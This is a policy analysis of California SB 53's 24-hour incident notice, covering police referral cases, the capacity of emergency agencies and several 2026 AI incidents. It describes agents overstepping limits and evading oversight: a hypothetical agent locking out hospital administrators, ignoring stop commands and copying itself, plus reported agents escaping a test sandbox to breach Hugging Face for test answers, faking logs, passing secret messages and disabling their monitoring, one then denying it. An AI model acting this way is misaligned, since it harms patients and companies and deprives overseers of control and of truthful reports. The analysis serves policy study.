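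Most published figures, including these from OpenAI and Anthropic, do not show how often a company went to the police about a user who might kill somebody. OpenAI reported 75,027 cases of suspected child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists banned accounts, child abuse reports and requests from law enforcement among Anthropic's statistics. Anthropic explains that the requests can include emergency ones, but in those cases the police contacted the company.

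A case that looks like an optional police referral may also require notice under SB 53. Suppose a reviewer at an AI company notices that a user has been asking about a pathogen, then learns that two of the user's neighbours are in hospital. The reviewer may treat this as another referral to be decided under the company's own standard. But by then it may be a critical safety incident, with a legal deadline the reviewer has never heard of. A company that keeps its user-safety team apart from its incident team could unintentionally miss the 24-hour deadline.

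### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The attacker then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the secondary school before committing suicide.

OpenAI had known about the attacker's account since June 2025. Its automated systems had flagged the account, human reviewers had looked at it, and the company had banned it for misusing ChatGPT to further violent activities. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen employees had discussed what to do, and that some had wanted to tell the Canadian police. The company decided not to because it concluded that the account didn't meet its threshold for a referral, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack.

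Politicians reacted angrily. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said it looked from the outside as though OpenAI could have prevented the deaths. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI representatives to Ottawa and said afterwards that they had brought no substantial new safety measures.

OpenAI described its changes in a letter to Solomon on 26 February. Besides loosening the referral standard, it promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back. It made the last promise because the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the attacker's name. The company also said that under the new standard it would have referred the account it banned in June. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

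Victims' families sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March 2026 and in federal court in San Francisco in April, alleging that the company knew the user was dangerous and failed to warn anyone. OpenAI's admission that it would now refer the account will probably come up in these cases, though a company can improve a policy without having been negligent before.

SB 53 wouldn't have covered the attack even if it had happened in California, but the case shows how much a decision can depend on the word "imminent", which the statute also uses. Employees who had read the conversations disagreed about them, and the threshold made waiting the more likely choice. A looser reading of the word might not have changed the result, because in June 2025 the attack was eight months away, and few people would call a danger that distant imminent. To catch a case like this, a company has to ignore how soon an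 attack might come, or at least give timing much less weight. OpenAI's new standard partly does this, but SB 53 doesn't.

It is harder to say whether a referral would have saved anyone. The RCMP said after the attack that officers had been to the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and that they had once seized guns there and later returned them. The police already had reasons to worry, so a call from OpenAI might have finally led them to act, or they might have recorded it and done nothing more. Public accounts don't settle this and may never do so.

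### The Parkland tip

On 14 February 2018, a 19-year-old shot and killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. Forty days earlier, on 5 January, a woman close to him had called the FBI's national tip line. The FBI disclosed the call two days after the shooting. It said she had described his guns, his desire to kill people, his erratic behaviour and his disturbing posts online, and had warned that he might carry out a school shooting.

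Under the FBI's rules, staff should have treated this as a potential threat to life and sent it to the Miami field office, which would have investigated, but they never did. David Bowdich, then the FBI's acting deputy director, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in March 2018 that the employee who took the call had searched the FBI's records and found an earlier warning that mentioned the same name. She discussed the call with a supervisor, and they closed the matter.

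The earlier warning came from a man in Mississippi who had seen a comment on his YouTube channel in September 2017. Somebody using the gunman's real name, Nikolas Cruz, had written that he was going to be "a professional school shooter". Agents interviewed the channel's owner but couldn't establish who had posted the comment, and they closed their inquiry the next month.

In 2022 the Justice Department, without admitting fault, agreed to pay about $127.5 million to settle 40 cases brought by survivors and victims' families. The FBI also changed how it supervises and reviews threats to life reported to the tip line, so its 2018 procedures are a poor guide to how it would handle a call today.

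The case matters for SB 53 because the woman had chosen a reasonable recipient. A developer that reported a dangerous incident to the same tip line would very likely satisfy the law, even if an employee there closed the matter an hour later. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to check that the warning reached anyone who could act, or to call again if nothing happens. A careful company would do both, and would call the field office directly rather than rely on the tip line to pass the message on.

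In the failed YouTube inquiry, the FBI had an alarming sentence and a name but couldn't connect them to a person. An AI company often has an e-mail address, payment details and IP addresses for the account. If the company includes these in its first call, the police can start looking for the person that night.

We can't tell from Parkland how the FBI would treat a notice from an AI company. The woman was a member of the public contacting a tip line that handled more than a million calls and online messages a year. A company with a named engineer on the line and logs to send might get more attention. But she described a teenager with guns, which any call-taker can understand, while a report that an AI agent has deceived its developer and copied itself to a server in Nevada would need much more explanation.

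### What the CyberTipline study found

The CyberTipline can show how a system performs when warnings arrive every day, which a single mistake like Parkland can't. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs this national system, which online platforms use to report child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires platforms to report such material when they find it, but not to search for it. NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them to the police. In 2023 it received more than 36 million reports.

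Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of the system in April 2024. (Pfefferkorn also wrote the 2026 analysis of chatbots and the Stored Communications Act.) The researchers interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, platform employees and NCMEC staff, and spent time at NCMEC's offices. Interviews were a sensible way to find out why a report goes nowhere, which you can't learn from a database of reports. But the interviews couldn't show how often each problem occurred, and people tend to be more forgiving of their own organisation's failings than of others'.

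The most obvious complaint was that police units received far more reports than they could investigate, and the reports often gave them no good basis for choosing which to pursue. A report about a person who had shared an old image as a tasteless joke might look identical to one about a person who was abusing a child, and officers could tell them apart only by investigating both.

Many reports lacked information that platforms had or could have collected, such as details that would identify the user. The researchers attributed this more to neglect than to bad faith. Platforms hadn't given engineers the time to fill in the form properly, and new safety staff didn't always know what an investigator needs. NCMEC also struggled to keep engineers because technology companies could pay them much more, and this slowed its efforts to link reports about the same suspect.

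Some of the trouble came from the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. Courts have sometimes applied it to NCMEC as well as to the police. If a platform's software flagged a file and no employee looked at it, NCMEC might be unable to open the file, and the police might need a warrant. Platforms often failed to make clear whether anyone had looked, and an unticked box could delay an officer by days.

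Since then, the REPORT Act, which became law in May 2024, has required platforms to preserve the material behind a report for a year instead of 90 days, which helps police who take months to reach a case. The number of reports fell by nearly half, to about 20.5 million in 2024, but this was partly because NCMEC began letting platforms combine related reports, so abuse didn't necessarily fall by as much. Some companies also say they now send better reports. xAI wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley that it had added internet addresses and session data to help locate users, along with names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers where it has them.

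The finding about volume barely applies to SB 53. The trigger for the 24-hour notice is so narrow that most police departments will probably never receive one, and nobody will have to sort through thousands of them.

The finding about thin reports applies almost completely to 24-hour notices. Platforms sent poor reports even though they had a standard form, a single recipient and years of practice, and a developer giving a 24-hour notice has none of these. The problem of what an employee had viewed applies too. If a company sends the police conversations that only its software has examined, a defence lawyer may later ask who read them first and with what authority. The developer can avoid some of this trouble by recording which employee read which messages, and when.

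SB 53 notices are also harder to interpret than CyberTipline reports because they are rare. An officer who receives one will almost certainly be seeing one for the first time, while specialised police units deal with child abuse reports every day and know what the fields mean, even when half of them are empty.

### The case against more referrals

The civil-liberties objection to companies reporting every user who frightens them is that most of those users are harmless and a police visit can do real damage. Such broad reporting can seem appealing after Tumbler Ridge.

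Even accurate software would flag mostly innocent people, as some invented but generous figures show. Suppose a company has a billion users, and one in ten million is planning an attack, which makes 100 people. Its software detects 90 of them and wrongly flags only one harmless user in 10,000. That would still produce about 100,000 false alarms, so more than 99.9% of the flagged users would be innocent. They would include novelists, people with violent intrusive thoughts, teenagers showing off, and researchers. Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but only by reading private conversations, which is part of what people object to.

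A police visit would merely embarrass some of those who remain, but it can be dangerous for a person in a mental health crisis, because officers sometimes arrive with guns drawn and little information. OpenAI made a similar argument when it defended its original threshold, saying that involving the police unnecessarily could distress young people and their families. Users may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it might report them. Some would be better off talking to a person anyway, but others would not talk to anyone.

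Another concern is that voluntary referrals bypass a legal safeguard. Police normally have to persuade a judge before they can get someone's messages, but not if a company volunteers them. The user may not know who decided to share the messages or on what evidence. Tech Jacks Solutions lists law enforcement among those who gain from Anthropic's policy, because it gives them access to conversations without formal legal process. The more governments press companies to make such referrals, the more the referrals resemble searches carried out on the government's behalf.

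People who want more referrals can reply that companies have options between reporting everyone and reporting no one. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the company's staff had already read the conversations and found them serious enough to ban the user. The intrusion on the user's privacy had already happened, and the only open question was whether to tell the police too. A company can also report fewer people, and in each report send only the relevant messages and say how confident it is. Banning a user without a referral can be the worst combination, because it alerts the user and the company can no longer see what the user does next.

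This reply seems right for the few cases that trained reviewers find truly alarming. It is a much less convincing defence of lower thresholds in general, because false alarms grow faster than real ones as a company refers less alarming cases. The public can't check where a company has set its threshold without knowing how many users it refers and what the police found when they followed up. Companies could publish the number of referrals now, but to publish the outcomes they would need the police to report back, which rarely happens.

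The privacy objection is weakest against the 24-hour notice. In most cases that trigger it, somebody has already died or been injured, and the notice describes an event rather than what a user might be thinking. If a model has escaped its developer's control, there may be no user to expose. Some privacy risk remains when a person caused the incident, but a developer that isn't sure who is responsible can describe the danger without naming anyone.

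## Could the agency that is told do anything about it?

An agency that receives a 24-hour notice can usually help the people in danger, but it can do little about the model without the developer's help. No likely recipient has a clear power to order a company to switch a model off, and SB 53 doesn't give that power to anyone. The Governor might have it in a declared emergency, and a judge could probably issue such an order, but neither would normally receive the notice.

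### Six things an agency needs

To act on a notice, an agency needs:

1. a line that someone answers, at 3 a.m. on a Sunday as well as in office hours;
2. staff who understand what the caller is describing;
3. a way to check that it is true;
4. legal authority to do what the situation calls for;
5. the means to do it, such as officers, a laboratory or access to the computers;
6. enough time before the harm happens.

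The table gives a rough judgement of how the main kinds of recipient would manage.

| | Local police | County and state health officers | Cal-CSIC | FBI | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Answered at all hours | Usually a duty officer at night | Night cover unclear | Answered at all hours | Answered at all hours |
| Understanding | Good on violence, poor on AI | Good on disease, poor on AI | Good on cyberattacks, some AI | Good on crime and cyberattacks | Good on cyberattacks, some AI |
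| Checking | Can visit the scene | Can examine patients and test samples | Can analyse computers if the victim agrees | Can investigate and get court orders | Depends mostly on what others share |
| Authority | Arrest, search, emergency entry | Isolation and quarantine | Coordination and assistance | Arrest and search under federal law | Very little over private companies |
| Means | Officers nearby | Few staff, but the sheriff can enforce orders | Response team, with military help if needed | Agents and technical teams nationwide | Advice and technical help |
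| Speed | Minutes | Hours or days | Probably hours | Hours | Hours or days |

Local police can respond fastest but are the least able to understand the report. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would understand it better but respond more slowly, and it has far fewer staff than at the start of 2025.

### Who answers, and would they understand?

California's 911 system handles more than 25 million calls a year at roughly 450 dispatch centers, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). It still relies on 1980s technology, and callers can struggle to get through in a disaster. Cal OES is replacing the system but paused the work in late 2024, after reports of lost or misrouted calls and outages at the first 23 centers to start moving voice calls to the new network. It now expects to finish in 2030, eight years later than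 first planned. These problems matter more to people at the scene than to a developer, which would often be calling a center's ordinary number from another city.

An AI incident takes longer to explain than a patient who can't breathe, so the caller should first give the hospital's address and the number of people at risk, and describe the model later.

The Governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed two positions, out of 1,914 at Cal OES, and $618,000 a year to set up the SB 53 channels for incident reports and confidential risk summaries. A subcommittee of the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review approved the request 2–1 in May 2026. Staffing one desk at all hours takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and employees take holidays, so two people can run a portal but can't monitor it every night. A developer that wanted to reach Cal OES at night would do better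 to call the State Warning Center.

Within the state government, Cal-CSIC is the office most likely to understand a notice about a cyberattack. By early 2025 it had filled 24 of the 26 positions in its 2023–24 budget request, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* (2025). Its staff include incident responders, intelligence analysts and forensic specialists. But the analysts often worked beyond standard hours to keep up, and even before SB 53 existed, the center estimated that analysing threats from generative AI would by itself require output to rise by 200%.

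The wider agency is under strain too. In Cal OES's *2025 Leadership Accountability Report*, managers warn that disasters and vacancies could weaken a workforce in which nearly 38% of employees are 50 or older. When the emergency operations center is busy with wildfires, an unusual call about software will compete with them for attention.

The State Auditor doesn't appear to have audited Cal-CSIC itself. The California State Auditor (2025) still classes the state's information security as high-risk, as it has since 2013, and names Cal OES as one of two agencies responsible for the risk from deteriorating water infrastructure. Neither finding shows how well Cal-CSIC would respond to an attack. The auditor's older criticisms of how Cal OES prepares for disasters and learns from them, discussed below with the exercises, are more relevant.

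CISA's decline is easier to document. At least 998 employees, more than a third of the workforce, left, lost their jobs or moved elsewhere in the first year of the second Trump administration, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA also closed offices that managed its partnerships with states and businesses. Those offices would have helped get a warning from Washington to a hospital in California. The acting director at the time said "we have the staff that we need", but by March 2026 his successor, Nick Andersen, was planning to hire more than 300 people to fill the gaps, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026).

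It isn't clear whether CISA will become more or less able to respond. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the President's budget proposed cutting up to 766 more full-time jobs even as CISA planned to recruit. But Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* describes how CISA has begun work on a classified system for judging which AI models are powerful enough to need government scrutiny. That work could give CISA some of the AI expertise that police and health departments lack, though the staff who evaluate models may not be the ones who take calls about incidents.

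### Checking whether it is true

Police can go to a hospital and see that its screens are blank, and a public health laboratory can test a blood sample. But neither can quickly establish that a particular AI model is responsible, because the best evidence is in the developer's logs.

An agency also has to check who is calling. Anyone can claim to work for an AI company, and police already deal with hoax callers who try to get armed officers sent to someone's home. The simplest protection is to call back on a number the agency already has. SB 53 doesn't require developers to give agencies such a number in advance, so a dispatcher might have to look for one on the company's website.

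Cal-CSIC is better equipped than most local agencies. Its forensics laboratory follows the evidence rules of federal investigations and has already supported some of them. Cal-CSIC is less capable with the computers that control physical equipment. Its laboratory for these systems, as Cal OES described it in 2025, covered only the energy sector and used older equipment donated by one utility. Specialists could study an attack on an electrical substation there, but not one on a hospital's infusion pumps or a water plant.

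Cal OES wrote that Cal-CSIC's limited view of the state's networks had also forced it to rely on voluntary reports from victims and left it reacting to attacks instead of preventing them. A developer's notice could help with this problem if it reached the center.

### What the police, the FBI and health officers may do

California police can arrest someone with a judge's warrant, or without one if they have probable cause to believe the person committed a felony. They normally need a warrant to search a home or office, which requires probable cause and a description of the place and the things they are looking for. A judge can approve the warrant electronically, so police may not have to wait until morning. It may cover computers used to commit a felony, so police could remove a server from a building.

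In an emergency, officers may enter without a warrant if they reasonably believe that someone inside needs help or is about to be seriously hurt. The US Supreme Court applied this rule in *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006) to officers who had seen a fight in a kitchen. The power lasts only as long as the emergency. In *Mincey v. Arizona* (1978), the court rejected a four-day search of an apartment after a shooting, because the danger had passed.

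These powers apply to people, places and objects. If a dangerous copy of a model is running on one computer in a rented office, officers could probably enter and unplug it to save a life, though no court seems to have considered such a case. But if the model is running on thousands of machines in several states, a local police department cannot stop it by unplugging the ones it can reach.

The FBI has similar powers under federal law and can use them nationwide. It can also ask for a warrant to search computers remotely when their location has been hidden, or when someone has damaged protected computers in at least five federal court districts. In 2021 a federal court in Texas let the FBI delete hackers' software from hundreds of private computers running Microsoft Exchange. The same approach might work against an agent that has spread to many machines, if the FBI can identify its files and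 get approval before it moves again.

A county health officer who has reason to believe that a communicable disease is present must take the measures necessary to stop it spreading. The officer can order sick people into isolation and exposed people into quarantine, and the sheriff can enforce those orders. The state Department of Public Health can also isolate or quarantine people and close off places. A local health officer can declare a health emergency when a disease or toxic agent is about to reach the community, but the declaration lapses after seven days unless the county's governing board ratifies it. These powers are strong against an outbreak, but applying them to software would require a very strained reading of the laws.

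Cal-CSIC and CISA mainly advise, coordinate and assist. CISA can issue binding orders to federal civilian agencies about their own networks, and it can subpoena internet providers to identify the owners of certain vulnerable systems. Neither power lets it take over a private hospital's network or shut down an AI company's model.

### Could anyone make a company stop a model?

SB 53 doesn't give anyone the power to inspect a developer's computers, restrict a model or suspend a service. A developer that reports on time has met its duty under the notice rule, even if it keeps the model running. It doesn't have to answer the agency's follow-up questions.

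The Governor has the broadest power under existing California law. Under the Emergency Services Act, a governor can proclaim a state of emergency when conditions of extreme peril are likely to be more than any single city or county can handle. The act lists cyberterrorism as one possible cause but allows for others. During the emergency, the Governor may use all the state's police power within the affected area, issue orders with the force of law and commandeer private property, for which the state must pay. Newsom used the act extensively in the pandemic, and in *Newsom v. Superior Court* (2021) a state appeals court confirmed that it lets a governor issue such orders.

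If a governor could close restaurants in 2020, ordering a San Francisco company to suspend a model that was attacking hospitals seems defensible. But a county could probably handle an attack on one hospital, so the Governor might have to wait until the attack spread. The company could also argue that its servers in Iowa are outside the affected area. And without a court injunction to back the order, a large company would have little to fear from disobeying it, because the standard criminal penalty for disobeying an emergency order is a fine of up to $1,000 or six months in jail.

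A court could act without an emergency proclamation. The Attorney General, a district attorney or a city attorney can ask a judge to stop a public nuisance, which includes conduct that endangers the health of a considerable number of people. The judge can issue a temporary order the same day. A model's attacks on hospitals could plausibly qualify, but the lawyers would need evidence from the developer to show what the model was doing and why a narrower measure wouldn't work.

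Compelling technical help is harder than ordering someone to stop. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so no appeals court settled how far such orders can go. An agency that needed a developer to build a tool for finding escaped copies could face the same dispute.

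In most emergencies nobody would need to force the developer to act, because it would want to stop the harm and could close one customer's account with little disruption. A disagreement is more likely if the only safe step is to suspend a whole model used by millions of people and many businesses, including other hospitals. The agency might think the danger justifies this, while the company thinks it has already fixed the problem. None of the usual recipients could settle that argument by itself. State advisers proposed a specific shutdown power in November 2026, which suggests they didn't want to rely on general powers.

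### A hospital in Fresno, hour by hour

Suppose a Fresno hospital pays a contractor to update its network, and the contractor uses an AI agent built on a San Francisco company's frontier model. The events and times are invented.

At 10 p.m. on Saturday, the agent hits an error. To finish its task, it locks out the administrators and ignores their commands to stop. The patient records go down, and then the screens nurses use to watch heart monitors. The hospital switches to paper and asks the county's emergency medical services agency to send ambulances elsewhere. At 11:15 p.m., a patient dies because nobody has seen an alarm. The developer doesn't know about any of this, because it can see only that a customer's account is sending an unusual number of commands.

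At 1 a.m. the developer's monitoring system flags the account. An engineer reads the log, recognises the name of a hospital and suspends the account, which cuts the agent off from the model. She doesn't need any agency's permission, and nobody else could have done it as fast. But the agent has left scripts running on the hospital's machines that don't need the model. The log also shows that the agent obtained passwords for hospitals in Bakersfield and Reno and started a second copy of itself through a cloud company that resells the model. The developer can't tell which of the cloud company's customers is running the copy.

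The contractor finally answers the phone at 3 a.m. and tells the engineer about the death. The developer now knows that a user has lost control of its model, that someone has died and that other patients are in danger. On the most natural reading of SB 53, the 24-hour notice period starts at this point.

At 3:30 a.m. the developer calls the Fresno police, which meets the 24-hour duty. Two officers go to the hospital, where the staff already know their computers have failed. The officers can secure the server room, take statements and make sure the coroner knows about the death. They have no obvious suspect to arrest, and they can't repair the network. The dispatcher leaves a message for a computer-crime detective who starts work on Monday.

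The notice stops with the police, although the developer still has information that could save lives. The list of scripts would help whoever is repairing the network, but the police aren't repairing it. The stolen passwords threaten hospitals outside Fresno, and the second copy could be running anywhere. SB 53 doesn't require the police to pass this information on or the developer to call anyone else.

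A careful developer also calls the FBI. A computer crime agent calls back at 5 a.m. and asks for the account records, internet addresses, command log and name of the cloud company. He can ask the cloud company to identify the customer and block the copy, and he can seek a warrant if it refuses. His colleagues in Nevada can call the hospital in Reno. He could do very little of this without an engineer to explain the log, so the developer has to keep one available all night.

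Cal-CSIC could help the Fresno hospital remove the scripts and restore its systems, if the hospital agrees. Cal OES can bring in people from the California Military Department when an incident is too big for Cal-CSIC's own team. CISA could warn other hospitals that use the same contractor.

The county began redirecting ambulances about five hours before the developer called anyone. For patients already in the Fresno hospital, that decision and the bedside nurses probably matter more than the notice. The notice could matter most to patients in Bakersfield and Reno, whose hospitals don't yet know they are at risk. If the developer had used its full 24 hours, the first call would have come at 3 a.m. on Monday.

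### If the danger were a pathogen or an escaped model

The agencies could do much more about a pathogen release. The FBI can look for a suspect and search a laboratory, while health officers trace contacts and isolate the sick, and none of them has to understand how a language model works. Switching off the model would do little, because the suspect already has its advice. The agencies would most want the suspect's conversations with the model, which might reveal the organism, any changes the suspect had tried to make to it and where the release was supposed to happen. That could save doctors days of testing. Delay could still be the main problem, since infected people may spread a disease before they feel ill, and the developer probably doesn't have to report anything until somebody has been harmed.

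Law enforcement and public safety agencies would be least suited to handling a model outside its developer's control, since there may be no suspect to arrest, patient to treat or known building to go to. The developer, the cloud companies and the owners of the affected computers have most of the technical means of containing it. The FBI could help find copies and obtain warrants, but the model might copy itself again while an agent was writing a warrant application. An agency would also have to trust the developer's account of what the model could do, even though the developer had just lost control of it. If the model had already hurt people, ambulance crews and hospitals would know how to treat them.

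### What have exercises and studies found?

Research on government response to AI emergencies has focused on loss of control, the kind of emergency that existing agencies are least suited to handle. In the 2025 RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments and developers also lack an agreed list of warning signs. Detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use.

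SB 53 solves only a small part of this problem. It sets a deadline for developers to report an incident, but it gives the agency no criteria for deciding whether to send one detective or open an emergency operations center. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers set escalation procedures in advance and practise them regularly, and that governments and developers agree on criteria for detecting a loss of control. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. A developer could then meet the reporting deadline and still notify the agency too late to contain the system.

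In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, he recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI has fewer systems it can attack. This distinction is useful for emergency planners. If control can still be regained, an agency needs the developer's help to find and stop the model. If it can't, the agency should spend its time protecting hospitals, power and water, and a notice would mainly help it decide what to protect.

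*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined the federal government's ability to detect and respond to three kinds of threat, including loss of control. It drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials also have to prepare for events whose form and timing they can't predict. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, argues for making policymakers more aware of possible AI crises and for responding to them quickly. According to The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, there is still no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Its point that "reporting is not response" is a fair criticism of SB 53 as well.

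China has gone further on paper. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing gives officials a reason to assign someone to handle such incidents, though it doesn't prove that anyone can.

Actual exercises have tested other parts of the problem. In RAND's Day After AGI series, participants play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In each scenario, they recommend a national response to an acute crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading. These exercises are good for finding disagreements about strategy, but they don't test whether a dispatcher in California would send a developer's warning to the right person.

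California's cyber exercises come closer to testing this. In June 2024 more than 200 people took part in Cyber Dawn, where military and civilian teams worked together in a simulated catastrophic cyberattack on the state. Cal-CSIC also joined Cyber Storm, an international exercise, in April 2024. It ran no exercises of its own in the 2023–24 budget year, but in August 2024 it started monthly three-day courses for up to 20 people. Cal OES reports who attended and what they practised, but not how quickly they found an intruder or whether they called the right agencies. It also acknowledges that participants could use only the training company's tools, which differ from those on many real networks.

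The state has been slow to learn from real emergencies. After a disaster, Cal OES is supposed to write an after-action report on what went well and badly. LAist reported that the State Auditor found in 2019 that Cal OES had finished only eight for the 65 emergencies proclaimed between 2014 and 2018. Cal OES counts its 180-day deadline from the end of the emergency declaration, which can stay open for years, according to a 2026 California Legislature bill analysis. Cal OES told LAist that the timing depends on the scale and complexity of the reviews. The auditor also criticised Cal OES in 2019 for not helping local governments plan for wildfires, as HSToday reported in *California Auditor Faults Counties, State for Lack of Wildfire Disaster Planning*. If counties needed more help to prepare for fires, they are unlikely to have prepared for AI incidents on their own.

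A small, cheap test would be more useful. If the managers of a county dispatch center agreed, a developer could phone the center one night and report an invented attack on a hospital. Observers would record how long the information took to reach somebody who could use it.

### Do responders need to understand AI?

There is a good argument that emergency services mostly don't need to know whether an AI caused an incident. They respond to consequences, such as injuries, power cuts and sick people, and these look much the same whatever caused them. A paramedic treats a burn the same way whether a person or an AI agent opened the valve. Emergency planners use the same command structures for floods, fires and attacks so that they don't need a separate organisation for each danger.

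This fits a broader argument for resilience. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as autonomous agents spread. If so, California will get more from backup systems and practised staff than from trying to foresee every failure. A hospital that can run safely on paper records for two days is better protected against AI agents, criminals and bad software updates.

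The argument holds for most of what happened in Fresno. Moving patients and repairing computers are familiar jobs. In 2021 a ransomware attack disrupted Scripps Health in San Diego for weeks, and neighbouring hospitals took in many of its patients without any knowledge of AI. Removing an intruder takes cybersecurity skill, but a developer's engineer can supply most of the AI expertise by phone. A police department needs a dispatcher who knows to connect that engineer to the FBI, rather than a machine-learning specialist on staff.

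It holds less well when the cause is still active. Hospital staff who restore their systems while an AI agent still has the passwords may have to restore them again, and an agent that reacts to their defences could be harder to remove than ordinary malicious software. The agency then needs to know when the model has really stopped, and perhaps only the developer can tell it.

The argument fails when the consequences haven't happened yet. This matters most for deception, which can be reportable before anyone is hurt. Suppose a developer reports that its model has falsified its logs and gained access to the controls of a water plant. The water is still clean and nobody is ill, so the county has to decide whether to shut the plant based only on a report from a company it may never have dealt with.

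## Has the duty been used or enforced since January 2026?

There is no publicly known 24-hour notice under SB 53, or penalty for failing to give one. The rule may not have applied yet. AI agents broke into several organisations' computers in 2026, but nobody has reported that they injured anyone or put a life at risk. In November the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the break-ins, apparently under older laws.

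### What is known about reports

Cal OES doesn't appear to have said whether it has received any 15-day reports. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that designed the two channels, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. She also said that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for a report. Since then, companies may have had nothing to report, reported in confidence, or ignored the law.

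The public should learn a little more in 2027. From 1 January, Cal OES must produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the Governor with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Only a few companies build frontier models, so if Cal OES has received just one or two reports, almost any detail could identify the company, which would give Cal OES a reason to say very little.

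The yearly report may never show how often developers give 24-hour notice. An incident enters the totals only if the developer also files a 15-day report. Even then, the four items the act requires on the Cal OES form don't include whether anyone was in imminent danger or whether the developer warned another authority. Cal OES could probably add both questions, because the act doesn't limit the form to those four items.

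Large developers also send Cal OES confidential risk summaries, which might tell it about agents that escaped during a test, but the summaries describe risks and don't list every incident. The Carnegie study that Ziosi co-wrote says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, its agents escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports OpenAI's explanation that the agents had identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers.

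Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only later that its own test was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, according to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*. A spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but KQED's account of this omits which ones and when. OpenAI may have contacted authorities much as SB 53 requires in an emergency, but nothing suggests that it considered this a 24-hour notice.

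Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was clearly right about two of the four kinds of critical safety incident, theft of model weights and loss of control, because both require that someone be hurt and nobody was.

He was probably right about harm from a catastrophic risk too. The agents carried out a cyberattack with little or no human supervision, one of the kinds of conduct the definition covers. But the risk also had to be large enough. An intruder on a platform used by so many companies could arguably cause more than $1 billion in damage, though public accounts don't show that these agents came close to doing so.

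Whether the agents' conduct counts as deception is much harder to decide. According to Mission Local's summary of an outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. If they faked the entries to hide their activity from OpenAI, they appear to have used deception to get around a developer's monitoring.

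SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI designed the test it was running to measure hacking, though KQED writes that the law expressly excludes that kind of evaluation.

The remaining question is whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents secretly coordinated and attacked a real company, which seems like decent evidence that it did. OpenAI could reply that the agents attacked only to pass a test, and that it had switched off safety filters that its public models normally have. Both arguments are reasonable, but a cautious company would have filed a 15-day report and let Cal OES decide. Snow may not have known about the fake logs, because the investigators published their findings later in August. Nothing public suggests that Cal OES has reconsidered.

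When Mission Local asked about the breach, Cal OES answered that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but the answer doesn't address the deception. Senator Scott Wiener told the same reporter that he believed SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the breach.

Whatever the answer on the 15-day report, OpenAI didn't owe a 24-hour notice, because nobody appears to have been in physical danger.

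### The Medicare portal and other incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

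SB 53 would not have shortened that delay. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the breach probably wasn't reportable unless the agent also deceived OpenAI. A required report would have gone to Cal OES, and the act doesn't include foreign governments among those Cal OES may send reports to.

By 16 October, OpenAI had described 19 incidents in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Four days later it described two more recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

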